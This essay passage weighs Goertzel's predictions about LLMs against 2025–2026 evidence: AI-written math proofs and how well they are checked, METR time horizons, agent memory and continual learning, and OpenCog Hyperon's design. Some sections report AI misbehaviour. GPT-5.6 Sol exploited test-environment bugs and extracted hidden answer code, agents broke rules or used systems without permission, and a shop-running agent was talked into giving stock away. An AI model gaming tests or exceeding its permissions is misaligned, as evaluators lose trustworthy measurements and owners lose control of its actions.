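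In a better-designed 2025 study, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues changed 279 hard competition problems just enough that the usual method no longer worked. The score of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by about 16 percentage points and that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by about 13. Some errors came from applying the familiar method without checking that it still fitted. Goertzel's theory predicts this behaviour, but the models still solved most of the altered problems.

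Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, is a separate problem. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match an older public set. Several smaller models did noticeably worse on the new problems than on the old ones, while GPT-4 and other leading models scored only slightly lower. So memorised answers can't explain GPT-4's success at school arithmetic.

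More recent contamination is harder to detect because a model may learn the style of a test without seeing its answers. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses this color code, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The foundation suspects that developers have trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not. A model can generate new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct reasoning, until few of the test's hidden puzzles are unfamiliar.

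Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) shows how well narrow preparation can work. A transformer with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data in a few hours, solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. It can do nothing else, and it scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports a score of 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 set without a neural network, by searching for the simplest program that fits the examples. High scores, especially on the first version, are therefore weak evidence of generality. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI also trained Astra on many games like those in ARC-AGI-3, although the benchmark's private games were new.

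### Research problems with known answers

Unsolved math problems avoid much of this difficulty because their answers can't be in the training data. They also bear on Goertzel's prediction that no transformer would reach the level of PhD research.

The first tests used new problems whose authors already knew the answers. Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of original problems by professional mathematicians. When Epoch introduced it in late 2024, none of the models tested, including GPT-4o, solved more than 2% of the problems. Epoch later added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. The best model scored about 5% on it in July 2025.

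In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4. Astra scored 97.6% on this version in September, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the problems changed. Wrong answer keys may have lowered the first score, but they can't account for a rise of more than 90 points. A bigger reservation is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of its problems and solutions, although Epoch withholds some.

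FrontierMath grades only final answers, so a model can sometimes get one right without a proof. First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, required complete proofs. The mathematicians who set it chose ten problems from their own research whose solutions they had not published. The Sociable reports that publicly available models confidently produced proofs for all ten, of which two survived expert review. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents attempts by a stronger internal model. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, at least five were probably correct, but experts found a mistake in one that OpenAI had been confident about. OpenAI's staff had also sometimes prompted the model to clarify or refine its reasoning.

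### Proofs that nobody had

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model answered a question that Paul Erdős posed in 1946: given $n$ points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than $n$. The model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs for some fixed $\delta$ above zero, which disproves the conjecture. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that $\delta = 0.014$ works. With $10^{100}$ points, the extra factor $n^\delta$ is only about 25, but it grows without limit as $n$ increases.

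noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes how mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI sent it privately to outside experts, and nine of them published a 19-page companion paper. One of the nine, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics".

This result is the strongest evidence against Goertzel's prediction because leading researchers in the field checked the proof line by line. A proof that settles an 80-year-old question would be outstanding in a doctoral thesis. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's design, so the model could in theory be something other than a transformer, but there is no sign of that. If it is a transformer, the prediction has failed for mathematics.

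In August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from a version of Astra. Willison (2026) noted that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. The proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that it took an unreleased model 88 hours, plus 17 more to formalise and verify.

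On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given an internal model roughly 4,000 problems, so perhaps one in eleven led to a result it considered worth publishing. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI said that almost every result came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), but the company did not publish the prompts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists exceptions to the usual procedure, including a result on the Riemann zeta function that a person edited for readability.

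### How much anyone has checked

OpenAI released many of the proofs with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about a third of the October results have formal proofs, while Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* gives a figure of 42% for the main results. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half had appeared without full verification. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The advisory group of mathematicians it consulted has not endorsed the findings.

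A Lean proof makes a logical mistake very unlikely, but someone still has to check that the formal statement is the one the paper claims. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the Lean version contains a valid solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

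In November, OpenAI announced that multiplying two $n \times n$ grids of numbers takes at least about $n^{9/4}$ operations by any method. Mathematicians had previously proved only that the exponent is at least 2. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the Lean proof covers only methods without division, while OpenAI's paper also claims the result for methods that use division. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* mentions that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the true exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's result.

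Human understanding is further behind. One of the October results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to approximate solutions to optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a Lean certificate but that apparently nobody yet understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, compared the paper to something written on psychedelics. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone when they heard rumours of the AI proof. A mathematician quoted in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found another paper so unintelligible that, as an editor, he would have thrown it away.

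Independent checking has advanced unevenly since then:

- In late October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logical problems take to solve. It published the proof in ordinary language and in Lean. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* names the experts leading the review, who include Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports a similar claim from Anthropic.
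- OpenAI also announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists is withholding it until they are convinced that it is correct, so outsiders can't assess it.
- On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of Valiant's hypothesis, a 1979 conjecture that some algebraic expressions are easy to define but impossible to compute efficiently. Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checking programs, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, which found no record of a full review by mathematicians.

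Machine checking is also becoming faster. Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, and two months later the company needed 30 hours. Quanta Magazine reports that experts accepted the translation. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups and says it found 96 small errors in 47 published papers. Papers by human mathematicians contain mistakes too, so a few withdrawals from OpenAI's collection don't discredit the rest. Most of the October results whose full claim is covered by Lean are probably right, but results with partial or no coverage are uncertain.

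### Did the models only recombine what they had read?

Some claimed discoveries have turned out to be retrieval. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found solutions in existing papers unknown to the mathematician who kept the list. Finding those papers is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model can go beyond its training text.

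Two of the August results are more interesting. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of very high dimension. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, says its main argument came from a paper he co-wrote in 2016, which OpenAI did not cite. The other showed that some groups, structures that algebraists use to study symmetry, cannot be closely approximated by simpler groups. The key step of that proof combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary".

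Goertzel could fairly call the second proof recombination, but its conclusion was in neither paper, and mathematicians had looked for it for years. Much human research also joins two known ideas that nobody had connected. If recombination can produce theorems that experts value, the fact that an LLM recombines no longer shows that its abilities are limited to what its training text contains.

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the Navier–Stokes problem, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. If they are right, the model did less on its own than OpenAI suggested, even if the theorem is true.

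The November results may do more than combine two papers. Root.cz reports that several of them share a new framework based on the geometry of tensors (grids of numbers with more than two dimensions), and sees this as a sign that AI is now creating general mathematical tools. The matrix paper also contained a result about a much-studied type of computing circuit, which OpenAI apparently overlooked but two outside researchers noticed. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that one of them, Or Zamir, thinks it could matter more than the main theorem. If these results survive review, it will be hard to maintain that the models lack mathematical originality, although it took people to recognise the importance of the circuit result.

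### Beyond problems with checkable answers

Mathematics suits these models unusually well because a Lean checker can provide the rewards for reinforcement learning and later reject failed attempts. Before Astra's release, the ARC Prize Foundation argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models work best when they know enough about the field and their answers can be scored exactly. A member of the OpenAI team that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad told Scientific American that the tasks relevant to AGI "won't be easy to judge as correct or not".

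Proof checking alone doesn't explain how the model found the unit-distance construction, though. Random search would never have reached it, so the model must have been good at choosing where to search. That ability may carry over to other theoretical work. The mathematical results don't test the choice of question, because people selected the roughly 4,000 problems.

Trials of AI-written research papers come closer to testing open-ended work. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. One scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. Sakana judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference, and workshops accept a far larger share of submissions.

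In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues set a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers intended for the NeurIPS conference, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both of their papers. A second run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers are a small sample, the judges knew the work they were comparing against, and neither model is the strongest now available.

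## How the models do in long work: autonomy, memory and learning

In 2023, Goertzel doubted that an LLM could keep working towards a complex goal for the weeks or months it takes people to write a research paper, because he thought LLMs lacked the right kinds of long-term memory. Using a distinction from the computer scientist Stan Franklin, he also called them programs rather than agents, because they only continue text that somebody else has started. He thought that even an LLM that pursued a user's goal would be far from having goals in the way people do.

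### From AutoGPT to coding agents

Goertzel's main example was AutoGPT, an open-source program from March 2023. The user typed in a goal, and AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 to write a plan and then carry out each step. Goertzel thought AutoGPT was more like an agent than ChatGPT was, but called it and similar systems "extremely simplistic". Users often saw AutoGPT repeat a step or lose track of the goal. Later in 2023, Megan Kinniment and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude on 12 realistic tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest ones.

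Today's coding agents still run a model in a loop with tools and notes, but the models are much stronger and developers have trained them for this kind of work. In February 2026, Andreas Kling, who leads the Ladybird web browser project, described using agents to translate much of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The agents wrote about 25,000 lines in two weeks, which he said would have taken him months. The new code had to produce exactly the same output as the old. Kling chose what to translate and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of short prompts.

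Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave agents more independence that month. He had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. After nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 in computing costs, they had written a 100,000-line program that could compile the Linux kernel. The code it produced ran slowly, and towards the end new features often broke old ones.

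These projects go far beyond what AutoGPT could do. But Kling's agents could compare their work with an existing program, and Carlini's had extensive tests, so the agents could find many of their mistakes without a person's help. Carlini also works for the company that sells the model.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, measures progress on longer tasks with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

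1. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
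4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

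The human times are for people new to the project. METR says that someone who already knew the code would often be faster, so a horizon overstates how much of an experienced employee's work an agent can do. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He also objects that the tasks are unrealistic because they rarely penalise mistakes and never require working with others. These are good reasons to distrust the horizon as a forecast of which jobs AI can do, but they matter less for comparing models, because every model faces the same tasks.

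### From 3.5 minutes to more than 16 hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The table combines some of those results with later ones.

| Model | Released or tested | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
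| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Unreliable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to more than 270 hours | Unreliable |

In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting error, which slightly lowered some of the January values. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the corrected horizon for Opus 4.5 as about 4.9 hours.

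*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The older set of tasks gave 109 days for the same period, so the estimate depends partly on which tasks METR chooses.

Values above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few tasks that the best models fail. To locate the point where success falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks on either side of it. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The interval for Opus 4.6 was already so wide that Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to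 measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating also made its time horizon hard to measure. METR (2026) found that the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its estimated horizon is about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts these attempts, and METR trusts neither figure.

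In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models were weaker at judgement. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rated the best designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

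METR is funded mostly by private philanthropies and free computing credits from the AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. It doesn't sell models, but it depends on the companies for early access to theirs, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published about Sol.

### What the 80% horizon shows about failure

The compounding-error argument assumes that an agent is equally likely to go wrong at every step. If so, its chance of success halves with each additional $h_{50}$ of task length:

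$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h_{50}}$$

Setting this to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

$$h_{80} = h_{50} \times \log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.32\, h_{50}$$

On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For GPT-5, METR's figures were 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, where the formula predicts 44 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

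Opus 4.5 therefore failed more often on short tasks than the formula predicts. A constant failure rate would give it a 94% chance of completing a 27-minute task, but its actual chance was 80%. On long tasks, it failed less often than the formula predicts. METR's two horizons imply a $\beta$ of about 0.58, which gives a 31% chance of completing a 19-hour task, compared with 6% under the constant rate. The 31% is an extrapolation from very few long tasks, so only the direction of the difference is informative.

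The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model. This fits well with GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours, since it always succeeded on some and always failed on others. Repairing errors along the way would also help a model on long tasks. In either case, length alone is a poor guide to where an agent will fail, and a user can't assume that a short task is safe to leave to an unsupervised agent. This also weakens the argument that small errors must make LLMs fail at long work.

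### Success rates inside the laboratories

The tasks researchers give agents at work are less tidy than METR's. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

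Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggled with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looked finished could contain errors that took people a lot of effort to correct.

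Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data discredits forecasts based on METR's chart. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, where the figure includes an allowance for impossible or ambiguous requests. He also calculates that a projection from METR's chart gives a task length 33 times the OpenAI figure at the same success rate.

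Part of that gap exists because METR and OpenAI measure task length differently. METR times people new to a project, while OpenAI estimates how long its own researchers would need. Naam says an expert may be up to ten times as fast as a newcomer, which could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. His benchmark figure is also a projection from a general index of ability, not a direct measurement by METR. Researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam is still right that the headline horizons exaggerate what an agent can do unsupervised in a real job.

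OpenAI sells coding agents, so it benefits from evidence that they are useful, but it also reported that they failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

### More activity, and how much more output?

Anthropic has reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, and that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August. The first figure doesn't show who decided what to build or how much of the code was routine. Anthropic based the second figure on its own models' ratings of the work.

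METR examined Anthropic's progress from inside the company between August and October 2026. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by the company's own index of benchmark scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but considered that share very uncertain. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement.

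Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid speeding up other developers. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and noted that METR did not think AI could yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a financial interest in appearing to progress quickly.

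In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model gave a far higher estimate, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In a 2025 trial, it had randomly allowed or forbidden AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers did in software they knew well. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. METR's later data suggested that newer tools probably did save time, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

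Studies of the wider software industry find a similar gap between activity and results. In September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang reported that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. When code is quick to write, testing, review and working out what people want may still limit output. Downloads can also take longer to increase than coding activity.

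METR has tested research gains more directly with a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR let six models try to improve an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. People had needed roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain, so they would have been much cheaper than the agents at the full budget. Stronger models have appeared since.

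### What notes can and can't replace

Agents that work for days depend on the notes and summaries that a harness keeps when a project overflows the context window. A harness can also use retrieval, which stores old material in pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and copies the pieces most similar to the current request into the context window.

All of these methods change the model's input but not the model itself. They can work very well. GPT-6 Astra, for example, played ARC-AGI-3 near-perfectly when its harness preserved its reasoning. But a model has to select what to write down before it is clear what will matter later. Retrieval can also miss a relevant passage, and a summary can leave out the detail that explains a bug.

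Notes also allow a limited kind of learning. If an agent writes "run the slow tests before changing the database" and follows that rule next month, its work has improved through experience. Notes help less with skills that are hard to put into words. A person who works in an unfamiliar programming language for a year learns to read it fluently, but a model with fixed weights has to consult its notes and work through the same explanation each time. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing memories.

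Goertzel expected roughly this problem. He wrote that "simply gluing long-term memory onto an LLM in a crude way" would not let it use that memory in all the ways long-term goals require. He wanted the memory deeply integrated with the LLM's knowledge, so that experience could change how the system understands things. Coding agents have shown that notes are enough for much more long work than he implied, but they haven't shown that notes can change a system's understanding in this way.

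### Updating the weights in use

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material changes weights that the model needs for older knowledge. Developers also keep weights fixed for safety, because they test a model before release and would have to keep testing one that changed every day.

In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a model write its own training material. Their system, SEAL, reads a passage, writes out its implications and trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the versions that lead to better answers later. Answering questions about the passages without the text in front of it, the model got 33% right before any training, 34% after training on the passages alone and 47% after training on its own material.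 But when it learned several passages in sequence, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

Jessy Lin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, reduced forgetting later that year. They used a model with a large table of memory slots and updated only the slots that a new fact activated much more than ordinary text did. After the model learned a set of new facts, its score on a test of older general knowledge fell by 89% with ordinary training and 71% with a common method that trains a small set of added weights, but only 11% with the selective updates. The model was small and the new material consisted of simple facts, so the result may not carry over to skills or to leading models.

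In January 2026, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues let an open model keep updating its weights while it tried to solve a single problem. The model improved the best known bound on a problem posed by Erdős and wrote programs for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as earlier ones. The researchers wanted one excellent solution to each problem, so they did not test whether the model retained its other abilities or could apply what it had learned to other problems.

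These experiments show that LLMs can learn by changing their weights after release, but none shows a model accumulating varied experience for months, as an employee does. If developers achieve that, it will remove one of the clearest differences between LLMs and people. It will also be a severe test of Goertzel's claim that LLMs would still fall short of AGI with modest upgrades such as online learning.

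### Persistence and goals of one's own

Keeping to a goal for weeks is a separate ability from choosing one. In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and answered customers, but it sold goods at a loss and let people talk it into discounts. It announced an end to the discounts, then offered them again within days. A later version, with newer models and better business software, mostly stopped losing money. But Wall Street Journal journalists who tried a similar shop persuaded the AI running it to give away its stock. Models have become better at keeping to a goal, but in these trials they did worst when people pushed against it.

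Goertzel also wrote that people's goals emerge from their minds and surroundings and shift as they develop. When people accept a task from someone else, they fit it into the rest of their lives, which he thought affects how they carry it out, especially in art and science. He linked LLMs' failures as artists and innovators to their lack of any such context. This link is speculative, since models produced the mathematical results while working on problems that people had selected.

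Agents choose subgoals all the time, such as writing a test before fixing a bug. In several cases in 2026, agents broke rules or used systems without permission, but they were generally pursuing tasks people had set.

Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Vienna, ran a more direct experiment in 2025. He gave agents based on six leading models a lasting memory and a loop in which to act, but no task. Some started their own projects, while others investigated their own thinking or wrote about their nature. Agents can produce goals without a user's request. But Szeider still told them in his instructions they were free to act, and 18 short runs can't show whether an agent would keep a goal for months, or revise it for good reasons as it gained experience.

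## Goertzel's alternative: OpenCog Hyperon

OpenCog Hyperon is software for building a mind around a shared store of explicit knowledge that several reasoning and learning methods can read and change. Goertzel finds lasting memory and continual learning missing in LLMs, and thinks designers have to provide for them from the start. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) distinguish the software from the plan for a mind that would run on it. The plan was first called OpenCog Prime, then CogPrime, and a revised version, PRIMUS, now guides the project.

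Most of the methods in the plan are decades old, and several have worked on their own for narrow purposes. Goertzel thinks combining them could produce general intelligence.

### The Atomspace

The shared store is the Atomspace. Everything in it is an atom, which is either a node, standing for a thing or an idea, or a link that connects other atoms. A small piece of an Atomspace about the people of one town might contain these links:

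1. "Choir member" to "instrument player", with a strength of 0.8, because 80% of choir members play an instrument.
2. "Instrument player" to "music reader", with a strength of 0.9.
3. "Tom" to link 1, with the label "doubts".

In an ordinary graph, a link joins two nodes, so a graph database would need an artificial node to stand for the claim that Tom doubts. In the Atomspace, a link can join any number of atoms, including other links. Mathematicians call such a structure a metagraph. Alexey Potapov, one of Hyperon's main designers, says that an existing graph database could imitate a metagraph, but that its search methods would be poorly suited to the job.

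The metagraph is typed, meaning that atoms can carry labels for what they are and how they can combine. It is also weighted, with numbers for how probable a statement is and how much attention it currently deserves.

This explicit form makes knowledge easier to correct. If link 1 turns out to be wrong, a program can find and revise the conclusions that depended on it, as long as the system recorded how it reached them. In an LLM, the same knowledge is spread across the weights, and researchers have only partial methods for finding and changing it. But a person or another program has to put the knowledge into the Atomspace in a form precise enough to search.

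### MeTTa

Hyperon programs are written in MeTTa, a language whose central operation is finding patterns in the Atomspace:

```
(plays Ana violin)
(plays Tom piano)
! (match &self (plays $x violin) (violinist $x))
```

The first two lines store facts. The exclamation mark makes the third line run immediately. That line searches the program's own Atomspace, `&self`, for anything that fits the pattern, in which the variable `$x` stands for the unknown part. The result is `(violinist Ana)`.

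Rules use an equals sign:

```
(= (reads-music $x) (plays-from-score $x))
(= (plays-from-score Ana) True)
! (reads-music Ana)
```

The interpreter uses the first rule to replace the question with `(plays-from-score Ana)`, finds the second rule and returns `True`. The same question about Tom returns `(plays-from-score Tom)` rather than `False`, because nothing in the Atomspace settles the matter. A program can also use the rules backwards, leaving the variable in place to find out who reads music.

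Rules are atoms too, so a MeTTa program can search, add and delete its own rules. Potapov considers this the main reason for having a new language. If the reasoning methods were written in Python, the system couldn't reason about them the way it reasons about everything else.

A MeTTa program still cannot examine some of the code it uses, because fast arithmetic, neural networks and even `match` run in other languages. Adam Vandervorst, another developer, describes a programmer who had used a comma to mean a pair. The programmer's code broke when the team changed `match` so that a comma joined two queries.

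Goertzel had long thought that AGI researchers should resist inventing programming languages, because so many had spent their careers on the language and never got to the AGI. But he says his team had already built enough prototypes to know what it needed.

### Probabilistic logic networks

Probabilistic logic networks (PLN), which Goertzel and three colleagues set out in a 2008 book, give each statement a strength and a confidence, whereas ordinary logic treats statements as true or false. The strength is a probability, and the confidence depends on the amount of evidence. One common formula for confidence is $n/(n+k)$, where $n$ is the number of observations and the designer chooses $k$. With $k = 10$, ten observations give a confidence of 0.5 and 90 give 0.9.

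PLN's revision rule combines separate bodies of evidence. If one survey found that 5 of 10 choir members played an instrument and another found that 75 of 90 did, the combined strength is 80/100, or 0.8.

The deduction rule draws a conclusion from two links. Suppose that a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 200 play an instrument and 300 read music. Of the players, 180 read music. If 80% of choir members play an instrument, what share of them read music? With $A$ for choir members, $B$ for players and $C$ for music readers, the rule is

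$$s_{AC} = s_{AB}\,s_{BC} + \frac{(1-s_{AB})(s_C - s_B\,s_{BC})}{1-s_B}$$

Here $s_{AB}$ is the share of $A$ that belongs to $B$, and $s_B$ is the share of the whole town that belongs to $B$. The inputs are $s_{AB} = 0.8$, $s_{BC} = 0.9$, $s_B = 0.2$ and $s_C = 0.3$, so

$$s_{AC} = 0.8 \times 0.9 + \frac{0.2 \times (0.3 - 0.18)}{0.8} = 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75$$

The first term counts the choir members who play an instrument, and the second counts those who don't. Across the town, 120 of the 800 non-players (15%) read music, and 15% of the 20% of the choir who don't play is 3% of the choir.

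The rule assumes that, once we know whether someone plays an instrument, choir membership tells us nothing more about whether they read music:

$$P(C \mid A, B) = P(C \mid B) \quad\text{and}\quad P(C \mid A, \text{not } B) = P(C \mid \text{not } B)$$

This independence assumption is probably false for a real choir, because singers often learn to read music in the choir itself. If 60% of the non-playing members can read music, the true figure is 84%. The four inputs alone hardly limit the answer. In a choir of ten, for example, they would be consistent with everyone reading music or with nobody reading it. The 0.75 is a reasonable default when nothing else is known, but a long chain of such defaults can produce a very inaccurate result.

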